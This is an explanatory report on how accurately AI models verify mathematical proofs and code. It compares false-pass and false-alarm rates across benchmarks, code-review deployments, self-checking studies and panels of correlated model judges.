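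Human experts can miss such faults too. One of Sun's invalid proofs was OpenAI's attempt at the second problem in First Proof's first round. OpenAI initially thought the proof was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). OpenAI had used ChatGPT for some of the verification.

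### Better generators make faults harder to catch

A false-pass rate can go out of date even if the checker stays the same. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checkers, cites an example from the conference paper *Variation in Verification* (Zhou et al., 2026). As the generator became stronger, the share of wrong solutions that one checker rejected fell from 68% to 17%, so its false-pass rate rose from 32% to 83%. This is probably because a strong generator makes fewer obvious mistakes, and those that remain are subtle.

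The same checker raised more false alarms on harder problems, rejecting 0.6% of correct solutions to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter. An average over all the problems would badly understate the false alarm rate for someone who only needs hard proofs checked.

The olympiad test fits this pattern. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 4 most easily. It was the weakest of the three generators, with only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were the hardest to catch, including for Gemini itself. But a checker can still pass flawed proofs from a much weaker model, as GPT-5 did with seven of the 48 in the test by Mahdavi and colleagues.

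Better generators also produce a higher share of sound proofs, which can hide how little a checker contributes. Suppose 20% of a generator's proofs are sound, and a checker passes 32% of unsound proofs (f = 0.32) and rejects 5% of sound ones (a = 0.05). A passed proof is then sound 43% of the time, roughly double the rate without checking. Now suppose a new generator gets 60% right, but f rises to 0.83 while a stays the same. A passed proof is now sound 63% of the time, which is better for the user, but the checker has added only three percentage points to the generator's 60%.

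### How much a pass is worth

The result from Mahdavi and colleagues can stand in for f in a rough calculation. They did not measure a, so assume that it is 0.05. If half of the candidate proofs are sound, a proof that passes is sound with probability

p = 0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 7/48) ≈ 0.87

If only one candidate in twenty is correct, p falls to about 0.26, so roughly three of every four passed proofs are wrong. The assumed value of a matters much less than that of b. Raising a to 0.25 only lowers the two results to 0.84 and 0.21.

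The second round of First Proof gives some realistic base rates. Referees passed 17 of the 39 AI-written proofs, or 44%. The rate varied greatly between systems working on the same ten problems. ProofCouncil, built by a team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, received passing grades on 6 of the 9 problems for which it returned a proof. Momus, a system from Princeton whose run had technical faults, received a passing grade on 1 of 10. The table applies the same calculation to both systems and shows how the result changes if f is at either end of its plausible range.

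| Share of candidates that are sound (b) | p if f = 0.07 | p if f = 7/48 | p if f = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (ProofCouncil) | 96% | 93% | 88% |
| 0.50 | 93% | 87% | 78% |
| 0.10 (Momus) | 60% | 42% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 42% | 26% | 16% |

The table is only an illustration, because GPT-5 did not check any of these systems' proofs in this way. It also treats every problem alike, but no system made substantial progress on the metric geometry problem, so any proof of it that a checker passed would have been a false pass.

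The mathematician who needed a p of 0.91 to use a lemma in a draft could accept a pass on ProofCouncil's work if f is 7/48, but not if f is 0.27. If only one candidate in twenty is sound, the mathematician could accept a pass only if f is below about 0.5%. To show that f is that low, a checker would have to be tested on about 600 faulty proofs and pass none of them. Sun's test had ten faulty proofs, and Mahdavi and colleagues' test of GPT-5 had 48.

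### Checking published papers

*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) reports a more favourable result from ordinary use. Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, used AI over several months to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed that all five were real. In some cases, the mistake was a stated theorem that had a counterexample.

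One of the five was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, a newer model than those in the benchmarks, found an error in the proof of one of the paper's theorems and added that the theorem still seemed to hold. A co-author had independently noticed the same error a few months earlier.

All five alarms were real, even though most published theorems are probably sound and so gave the checker many chances to raise a false alarm. If about 30 of the papers were sound, a checker with GPT-5.5's false-alarm rate on *AdvancedMathBench* would have wrongly flagged about six. This one wrongly flagged none, which suggests that its false-alarm rate was below about 10%. But the sample is small, and a checker whose alarms were real only 55% of the time would still raise five real alarms in a row about once in twenty tries.

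The alarms were also quick to check. Castillo-Ramirez points out that confirming a specific objection, such as a lemma that fails for n = 2, can take a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. So an AI check is worth running on a published paper even if it misses many mistakes.

But the exercise tests only the AI's alarms, not its passes. Nobody has checked the unflagged papers for mistakes, and Castillo-Ramirez says the number the AI missed is unknown. If all of those papers are sound, the AI caught every faulty paper and f was zero. If five of them contain mistakes, it missed half of the faulty papers, and its five alarms would still all be correct.

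## How often models misjudge code

Error rates are easier to measure on short programs than on proofs, because a researcher can put a bug into a correct program and know which version is faulty. Jin and Chen used such pairs of programs for over 700 short Python tasks, each described in words. The five models had to judge the programs without running any code. The paper appeared in March 2026, but the newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

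Jin and Chen asked the question in three ways. The first prompt asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for a short explanation, and the third asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, the reasons and a corrected program. The table shows the results for two of the models on MBPP, the largest of the three sets of tasks.

| Prompt | GPT-4o: faulty programs passed (f) | GPT-4o: sound programs rejected (a) | Gemini 2.0 Flash: faulty programs passed (f) | Gemini 2.0 Flash: sound programs rejected (a) |
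|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 3.7% | 35.9% | 10.3% | 34.7% |
| Verdict and explanation | 0% | 74.1% | 11.1% | 35.1% |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | near 0% | 87.9% | 7.7% | 39.6% |

Even when asked only for a verdict, both models rejected more than a third of the correct programs. GPT-4o became much stricter with each further request. From the first prompt to the third, its false alarms rose from 184 to 451, while its false passes fell from 19 to almost none. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed much less, and asking for an explanation made Mistral Small 3.1 more lenient on MBPP. But the third prompt produced more false alarms than the first for all five models on all three sets of tasks.

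Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of these false alarms by the reason given. In 48%, the reason was a supposed logic error, often with no example of an input on which the program would fail. In 14%, it was a requirement that was not in the description. Another 13% were about supposed boundary mistakes, such as "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to", and 12% came from misreading the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

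The explanations were also unreliable when the verdict was right. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty MBPP program, it described the symptom correctly 95% of the time but the type of bug only 71% of the time. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases. In 93% of them, it rejected a program while arguing that the program was correct, so a developer who read the explanation could have overruled the verdict.

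Some of the apparent false alarms may not be mistakes by the model. A one-sentence description can often be read in more than one way, and Jin and Chen acknowledge that a model could reject a program because it interpreted the description in a different but plausible way. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) describes a few programs that the model correctly judged to be wrong even though they had passed their tests. Neither problem is likely to account for a false-alarm rate of 74%, particularly as GPT-4o accepted many of the same programs when it did not have to explain its judgment.

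### When a stricter prompt is worth it

Suppose a team uses GPT-4o to check programs like those in MBPP and has to choose between the first two prompts. Asking for an explanation lowers f by 3.7 percentage points and raises a by 38.2. If a share b of the programs is sound, each program checked brings on average 0.037(1 − b) fewer false passes and 0.382b more false alarms. The stricter prompt therefore costs less overall when

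C_pass / C_alarm > (0.382 / 0.037) × b / (1 − b)

| Share of programs that are faulty (1 − b) | A false pass must cost at least |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 false alarms |
| 50% | 10 false alarms |
| 10% | 93 false alarms |
| 1% | about 1,000 false alarms |

If a bug that reaches users takes up 20 hours of the team's time and a false alarm takes up half an hour (a ratio of 40), the stricter prompt saves time overall only when more than about a fifth of the programs are faulty. If a tenth were faulty, only 23% of GPT-4o's rejections would be right under the first prompt, and 13% under the second.

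The figure of 10 is rough because it is based on 19 false passes. From sampling error alone, the true value could be anywhere from about 7 to 16. The calculation also assumes that a false alarm is equally bad under both prompts. An explanation might make a false alarm quicker to dismiss, which would favour the second prompt, but a confident and mistaken description of a logic error might take longer to refute than a bare "no".

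The third prompt raised false alarms by another 14 points when there were almost no false passes left to prevent. On the verdicts alone, it is worse than the second prompt no matter how false passes are weighted against false alarms. However, running the proposed fix beside the original program can expose some of the false alarms.

### Reviewers that can read the whole project

In ordinary software work, a reviewer judges a change to a large program, and much of the information needed is in other files. Trębacz and colleagues had experienced engineers grade AI comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 had access to little more than the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to all the project's files and the ability to run code, it caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms. Special training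 for code review improved the results further.

A prompt usually can't raise both a reviewer's coverage (the share of real faults that it reports) and the precision of its alarms at once. When Trębacz and colleagues told the reviewer to report more of its findings, coverage rose and precision fell. GPT-5.1-Codex, with repository access and special tooling, had a better trade-off curve than GPT-5, so a team could get more coverage at the same precision, or more precision at the same coverage.

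Human grades are an imperfect standard because engineers who grade comments quickly may count some real faults as false alarms. In a talk about the work, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. Trębacz had also dismissed comments on familiar code, then found after an hour of investigation that the reviewer was right.

### What developers do with the comments

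After OpenAI deployed the reviewer, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This rate doesn't measure missed faults, because a missed fault produces no comment. Suppose a batch of changes contains 100 faults. One reviewer makes 20 comments, 10 of which lead to fixes, and another makes 160, 80 of which lead to fixes. Both score 50%, but the first misses 90 faults and the second misses 20.

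The 52.7% figure is also not the precision of alarms, because developers may accept a harmless but pointless suggestion or leave a real but minor flaw alone. Two comparisons of deployed reviewers from around 2026 show how much the result depends on what counts as success. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 54,713 comments in 341 Python projects and counted a comment as resolved when someone marked its discussion resolved on GitHub. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao used a language model to judge whether developers had addressed each comment by the time they merged the change. Zhao's comparison comes from Cursor, which sells one of the reviewers.

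| Reviewer | Marked resolved (Cynthia and colleagues) | Addressed before merging (Zhao) |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 72.9% | 46.7% |
| Cursor | 67.2% | 78.1% |
| Codex | 54.8% | 45.1% |

Copilot leads Cursor on one measure but trails it by more than 30 points on the other. The two comparisons used different projects, but the way each measure is defined probably also contributes to the change in ranking. Only 18% of Copilot's resolved comments concerned functional defects, compared with 88% of Cursor's and 89% of Codex's. Many of Copilot's comments were about documentation or alternative ways to write the code.

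Zhao overcounts false alarms by treating unresolved comments as false alarms. Cynthia and colleagues read the discussions of 470 unresolved comments and found that developers had rejected 14% as incorrect. Developers said the design was intentional in response to another 24%, and accepted a further 24% without marking them resolved. These proportions apply only to comments that drew a reply, and most unresolved comments got none.

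A review comment can be counted as resolved while the fault it describes remains. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, built artificial histories of small Python programs in which some repairs were partial and later changes undid others. A rule that treated a fault as resolved once the commented lines had changed was wrong in 73% of the cases where the fault remained. Alenezi designed the histories to include such cases, so the figure doesn't show how common they are in real projects.

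Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports a much better result for the company's own reviewer, with Anthropic engineers marking fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. But engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it, so the true share of false alarms could be higher. According to InfoQ (2026), the share of Anthropic's code changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the system. If most of those comments were sound, earlier reviews must have missed a lot, but the increase doesn't show how much the new reviewer misses.

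Even a figure labelled "recall", the usual name for coverage, may leave out missed faults. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) uses the word for the share of adopted suggestions that came from its AI reviewer rather than a person. If the AI reviewer and the people all miss a bug, the calculation leaves it out.

Cursor reports that its AI reviewer went from flagging 0.4 bugs per review to 0.7, while the share of flagged bugs that were resolved rose from 52% to over 70%. Resolved bugs per review therefore rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. If the code was no buggier than before, the reviewer was probably catching more of the real bugs, though the share it caught is still unknown.

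### Testing reviewers on known bugs

Counting missed bugs requires code changes with known bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 such changes from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes were merged, and developers had found the other half later. The AI reviewers could explore the project and run code, but nobody told them the changes contained bugs.

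Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the known bugs in its first five findings. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, identified 47.7%. Counting only the first finding lowers Opus 5's coverage to 42%, and counting the first ten raises it to 77%. Opus 5 identified 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64% of those they had missed. The test does not include bugs that nobody has found yet, and if those are harder still, Opus 5's true coverage is lower.

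Deployed products can do far worse. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 174 changes to Python projects. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found 8.1% of the known bugs, but the language models that judged its comments rated 78% of the comments useful. A developer who saw only the comments could easily think the reviewer was thorough.

The best systems in this test found about a third of the bugs. They used older models than Opus 5 and reviewed the changed lines without exploring the project. GPT-5-mini found 34% of the bugs in this test and about 44% in the test by Yang and colleagues. That suggests newer models account for much of the difference between one-third and 72%, though the bugs and the judging also differed.

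A reviewer can miss a known bug without giving a false pass, because it might object to something else in the change. Even then, the known bug may still reach users. Neither test measures a, because neither includes changes that experts had confirmed to be sound. Opus 5 reported about six findings per change, and Yang and colleagues checked only whether one of them matched the known bug.

When reviewers missed a bug, they had usually opened the right file but failed to diagnose the problem. Across six leading models, the reviewer opened the file containing the bug in 96% of runs and commented on that file in 80%, but identified the bug in only 56%. In one case from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the author's description both stated what the code was supposed to do. Running the code might have shown that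 it did something else, but reviewers ran code in only 8% of their steps.

Coverage fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two private company repositories. Only 23% of the bugs in those repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. This difference explained about a fifth of the drop. A company can't assume a published figure applies to its own code. Yang and colleagues recommend that teams build a test from their own history by tracing fixed bugs back to the changes that introduced them.

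Newer models still raise false alarms. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), leading general-purpose models wrongly reported vulnerabilities in 15% to 46% of harmless functions. The paper promotes a specialised model with a rate of 9.7%, so its authors have an interest in the comparison. In *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.5 was the best of 27 models at locating vulnerabilities but also comparatively prone to flagging files in projects whose developers had already fixed the flaw.

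### Why code checkers reject more and proof checkers accept more

The models in Jin and Chen's test mostly erred by rejecting sound programs, while many models that checked proofs erred by accepting faulty ones. Model age does not explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 41% of faulty olympiad solutions and rejected 2% of sound ones. When asked only for a verdict, its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 7% of faulty MBPP programs and rejected 59% of sound ones.

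The kind of fault probably helps explain the low false-pass rates. Many of Jin and Chen's bugs were planted in programs a few lines long, while the faulty proofs contained mistakes that a capable model had made and failed to catch. Code reviewers miss many bugs in real projects. Results collected by Gupta and Joshi suggest that the kind of fault matters within mathematics too. One checker, tested on artificially corrupted answers, passed only 2% of them and rejected 39% of correct answers, rates close to GPT-4o's on MBPP. A different checker, tested on MATH-500, passed 34% of wrong answers and rejected 16% of correct ones. This comparison is only suggestive, because the checkers differed as well as the answers.

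Vague requirements partly explain why the models rejected so many sound programs, which planted bugs can't explain. A theorem normally states its conditions, but a short description of a program leaves many unstated, and a model can fill the gaps with invented requirements. Such inventions and misreadings made up 26% of the reasons that Jin and Chen sorted. This explanation also fits the improvement that Trębacz and colleagues saw when GPT-5 could read the whole project, and the replies from developers that a design was intentional. But vagueness does not account for the 48% of false alarms that alleged a logic error.

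The prompt is only part of the cause. Models were already too strict when asked only for a verdict, and asking for explanations and fixes produced more false alarms in every comparison.

Two other explanations are plausible but have less support. One is authorship, since people wrote most of the sound programs in standard coding sets, while AI systems wrote most of the proofs. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* found that models judged human-written code more harshly, perhaps because it looks less natural to them. The proof tests did not compare human and AI authors, so they can't show whether authorship matters for proofs. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* offers the other explanation, that training data over-represents vulnerable code. That would explain false alarms about security, but high false-alarm rates alone can't confirm it.

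The contrast also has exceptions. GPT-5.5 leaned only slightly towards accepting the advanced proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*. To isolate the effect of subject matter, a study would have to give one model the same prompt for proofs and programs from the same generator, with naturally occurring faults.

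## How well models check their own reasoning

People often ask an assistant to check a proof or program it has just written. Error rates measured on work the assistant didn't write may not apply to these self-checks. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether self-checks help at all.

### Early gains and a reversal

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, described a method that samples several answers to a question and tests each by working backwards. Suppose a shop sells 12 boxes of 6 eggs and the model answers that this makes 72 eggs. The method hides the 12, states that there are 72 eggs, and asks the model how many boxes there were. It picks the answer that most often leads the model back to the hidden numbers. The researchers reported that this raised an OpenAI model's accuracy from 60.8% to 65.1% on GSM8K, a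 set of school word problems.

The gain was much smaller over a stronger baseline. Taking the most common of several answers scored 78.0%, and adding the backward check raised this only to 78.3%. The method also only ranks answers, so it doesn't decide whether a single answer is good enough to accept, which is what someone with one finished proof has to do.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and revise their answers without any outside information. The models struggled to correct themselves, and some became less accurate. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two, so the revisions changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the model revised only the wrong answers, but a user who already knew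 which answers were wrong would not need the check.

### GPT-4 against a sound checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured which errors cause this kind of decline. They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four tasks whose answers a simple program can check. In Game of 24, the model must combine four given numbers into an expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. In Blocksworld, it must find a series of moves that rearranges stacked blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the actions and objects renamed.

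Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 propose an answer and then check it in a separate query. The run ended if the answer passed; otherwise, GPT-4 received the criticism and all its earlier attempts and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced the GPT-4 checker with a program that always gives the right verdict. They also tried giving GPT-4 no feedback and asking it the original question up to 15 times, stopping when the program passed an answer.

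| Task | Solved at first attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program gives a pass or fail | Program checks fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Self-checking lowered accuracy on three tasks and raised it on Blocksworld. The drops were only two problems on Game of 24 and four on Mystery Blocksworld, so the clearest evidence of harm is from graph colouring. A separate test of GPT-4's verdicts helps explain the results. The last column gives (1 − a)/f, the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is sound.

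| Task | Faulty answers passed (f) | Sound answers rejected (a) | Effect of a pass on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | × 7.6 |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | × 0.6 |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | × 4.6 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | × 5.8 |

GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct network colourings. When a loop relies on these checks, each false alarm discards a right answer and prompts another, which will probably be wrong. GPT-4's criticisms didn't help either, since they often cited links that the networks did not contain. Its rare passes were no evidence that a colouring was correct, because it passed a slightly larger share of the faulty colourings than of the correct ones.

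GPT-4 marked some Game of 24 answers as wrong after correctly calculating that they came to 24. On Mystery Blocksworld, it judged 80% of the answers correctly, but only because most of them were wrong and it rejected nearly everything.

GPT-4 solved more problems in every task when the program checked its answers, and fresh attempts did about as well as attempts made after GPT-4 was told that the last one had passed or failed. Most of the benefit therefore came from making many guesses and reliably recognising a right one. The exception was Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems when the program pointed out the first mistaken move, compared with 60% when it gave only a pass or fail.

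### What reasoning models changed

Newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and often check themselves along the way. Lu and colleagues searched models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of the solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They suggest that the stronger models gained almost nothing from a separate check of their own answers because they had already checked their work while solving the problem, which would leave few faults they could still find.

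A second check that helps little is weak evidence that a model can't check its own work. But a model may also write "let me check" without then doing a useful check. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which most such remarks had little effect on the final answer.

Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training. Training raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy at solving problems by 35 percentage points. Afterwards, the models passed more of their own wrong answers, and self-checking improved their results less than before. But they became more useful for checking answers from other model families.

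*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a benchmark presented at the NeurIPS conference, reports that self-correction methods can improve accuracy. This is more favourable than Huang and colleagues' conclusion but doesn't contradict it, because some of the methods the benchmark tests use outside information and others rely on extra training.

### Inability, leniency or repeated mistakes

A self-check can fail because the model can't tell sound work from faulty work or is too lenient, regardless of who wrote the work. It can also fail because the model repeats, when checking, the mistake it made when writing.

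Each cause of poor self-checking produces a different pattern of errors. If a model lacks the ability to check, its verdicts barely change the odds that an answer is sound. If it is lenient, it passes many faulty answers and rejects few sound ones, whoever wrote them. If it repeats its own mistakes, it passes its own faulty answers more often than other models' faulty answers whose errors are equally hard to spot. GPT-4's failure at graph colouring looks like inability, because the model mostly raised false alarms, whereas leniency and repeated mistakes would both have produced false passes.

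The best-controlled evidence for repeated mistakes comes from medicine. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a new context. They passed 71% of their wrong answers, and nearly half of all their verdicts were mistaken.

Each model then judged wrong answers from all six models, without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how often the other models passed each generator's wrong answers. After these adjustments, the odds that a model would pass a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. A model that passed half of the other models' wrong answers would therefore pass about 70% to 90% of similar wrong answers of its own.

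When asked the same question again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, the models also gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. This suggests that the mistakes come more from persistently misreading the image than from repeating an answer they could see. When the models used their own verdicts as feedback for five rounds, they corrected at most 6% of the initially wrong answers in any of the five datasets.

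These models are much smaller than the leading ones, and medical images are unusually hard for them to check, so the effect may not be the same size for proofs or code. If it were, a model that passed 15% of other authors' faulty proofs would pass 29% to 60% of its own, because the odds would be 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. If half of the submitted proofs were sound and the model rejected 5% of sound ones, a proof it passed would have a 61% to 77% chance of being sound if the model had written it, compared with 86% if another author had.

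Other comparisons had similar results but weaker controls. In *RiddleBench*, Halder, Saji and colleagues (2025) gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B flawed solutions to logic puzzles, such as working out who sits next to whom. QwQ-32B flagged 17% of its own flawed solutions and 44% of those by DeepSeek-R1. Excluding runs that hit a length limit before reaching a verdict, the figures are 20% and 49%.

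However, the two sets contain different errors. QwQ-32B's own set consists of puzzles it had already failed to solve, so they may also have been harder for it to check. Having DeepSeek-R1 judge both sets would help settle this. If DeepSeek-R1 also missed more of QwQ-32B's errors, those errors were probably just harder to spot.

In the olympiad test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble catching its own mistakes. Pandit and colleagues report that GPT-5 also found those mistakes the hardest to catch, so Gemini's result may be due to their difficulty rather than a blind spot for its own work. Claude Sonnet 4 marked most steps correct no matter which model wrote them, so it was either too lenient or unable to find the errors.

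Gemini rejected about 7% of its own sound steps, compared with 15% of GPT-5's. Familiar reasoning may be easier for a model to follow, which would prevent some false alarms even if it also let some faults through.

Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's reviewer caught a larger share of known faults in human-written code than in code written by the same underlying model. The gap grew when the reviewer had less time to reason. But the test included only faults that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, and no unrelated model reviewed the same code for comparison, so the model's own code may simply have contained subtler faults. The difference was modest in everyday use, where developers changed their code after 46% of comments on the model's changes and 53% of comments on human ones.

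Lu and colleagues found that the more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one model passed the other's wrong answers. This suggests that a checker has blind spots in other models' work as well as its own. A checker from another company can therefore share some of the generator's blind spots if it reasons in much the same way.

### The case for self-checking

Checking can still be easier than solving. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own olympiad solutions, they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly on all but a few problems. Pandit and colleagues conclude that a checker may not need to be as capable as the model whose work it checks.

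A checker that marks every step correct would be right as often as the generator was. The models did better than that, so they must have caught more faulty steps than they rejected sound ones. That standard is fairly easy to meet. If a generator gets 60% of its steps right, a checker that catches only a quarter of the faulty steps and rejects 5% of the sound ones will judge 67% of all steps correctly.

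Checking code can also take less work than writing it. Trębacz and colleagues note that writing a correct change to a program may require a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong may take only one well-chosen test. In their experiment, the reviewer found many of the known serious faults using a small fraction of the computation used to write the code.

Lu and colleagues found that checking improved results more on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions. A completed Sudoku grid is easy to check against the rules even if it was hard to fill in, whereas checking an obscure fact takes much the same knowledge as answering the question did.

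Models can also learn to check. Chen and colleagues trained three small Qwen2.5 models either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own solutions. To train a model to judge, they sampled its solutions, compared the final answers with known ones, and selected equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. They rewarded the model for each correct verdict. They tested how well all the models judged solutions by another model.

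| Model | Correct verdicts before training | After training to solve | After training to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems had little effect on the smallest model's checking and made the middle-sized model's checking worse. Training to check improved checking in all three models, though for the largest it was barely better than training to solve. Training to check also made the models about as good at solving problems as training to solve did. The largest model averaged 38.4% on problems after training to check, compared with 38.9% after training to solve, and used about a quarter as much text.

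These are small models, and a solution counted as right if its final answer was right, even if the reasoning was flawed. The accuracy figures also don't separate false passes from false alarms. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) applies a related approach to whole proofs. DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs, used its grades to train a proof generator, and rewarded the generator for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before submitting them.

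### Why nine checkers may count as two

If a model can't reliably check its own work, one remedy is to have several others check it. This works best when their errors are independent. For example, if two checkers each pass 20% of faulty proofs, and their errors are independent, only 4% will get past both. The second checker adds much less if both tend to miss the same faults.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI models from seven families as judges and found that together they carried about two effective votes. Gupta and Joshi repeat this finding. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people.

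For each pair of models, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models are always wrong together. The average correlation φ was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts it into an effective number of judges:

effective judges = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Here k is the actual number of judges. At this level of correlation, the result cannot exceed 1/φ, about 2.6, however many judges are added. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimates that unanimous verdicts would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time if the judges' errors had been independent.

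The same correlation would make the pair of proof checkers considerably less effective. If each checker passes a share f = 0.2 of faulty proofs, and their errors on those proofs have a correlation of φ = 0.391, both would pass f² + φf(1 − f), or about 10%, of faulty proofs. Adding the second checker would therefore halve the false passes. If the errors were independent, it would cut them to a fifth, or 4% of faulty proofs.

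Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem, because errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than between families. The pair with the most closely matched errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering increased the correlation.

Some of these shared errors may reflect questions with no clear right answer. But the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, and to 2.0 on a test of choosing the better of two responses. None of the tasks involved checking proofs, and Kohli warns that the correlation may differ for code review.

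Correlated judges can still be worth combining. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Model family mattered more in this study, with an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Adding a new model was therefore more useful than adding a new prompt for the same model.

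*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) explains that the formula for the effective number of votes describes how errors average out once they are put on a common scale. Nine judges that count as two effective votes won't necessarily have the same majority-vote accuracy as two independent judges. A more informative test for a particular kind of proof or program is to give the checkers known faulty examples and count how many every checker passes.

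### What a new context, another model or a tool can fix

Starting a new conversation removes the generator's earlier reasoning, which might otherwise lead the checker to the same conclusion. But it doesn't give the model any new ability or knowledge. The models in the medical study always judged answers in a new conversation, and they still favoured their own errors.

Changing the task as well can help. Jin and colleagues had the same models turn a disputed answer into a narrow question about the image, such as one that distinguishes two possible findings. The models then answered it in a new context, without seeing either candidate answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the models had passed, but it also withdrew the pass from 12% of the correct answers they had passed. The backward check from 2022 has a similar advantage, because recovering a hidden number requires a different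 calculation from the original one.

A second model can catch mistakes that the generator would repeat, provided the two don't share blind spots, but its independence can't make up for a lack of skill. Claude Sonnet 4 passed far more of the faulty olympiad solutions than GPT-5 did, so replacing GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4 just to get an independent opinion would probably let more faults through. A second model can also be just as lenient as the first.

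An outside tool can supply an ability the model lacks. If a program calculates that a proposed Game of 24 expression equals 20, the answer is wrong, however confident GPT-4 is in it. Other models can make the same mistake as GPT-4, but the calculation doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

But the tool checks only the question it receives. The rules of the four puzzles were already precise enough for a program to apply. For a proof in English or a loosely described program, someone first has to write a formal statement or a set of tests. If the generator writes those too, it can build the same misunderstanding into both the work and the check.

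## Yes-or-no verdicts and graded confidence

Instead of answering yes or no, a checker can grade the work, estimate the probability that it is sound, or leave the question open. The form of the report limits what the user can do next.

| Report | Example | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "correct" | accept or reject, at whatever strictness the checker happens to have |
| Grade | 5 out of 7 | compare several attempts and choose one to repair |
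| Probability | 0.75 | set the bar for acceptance according to the costs |
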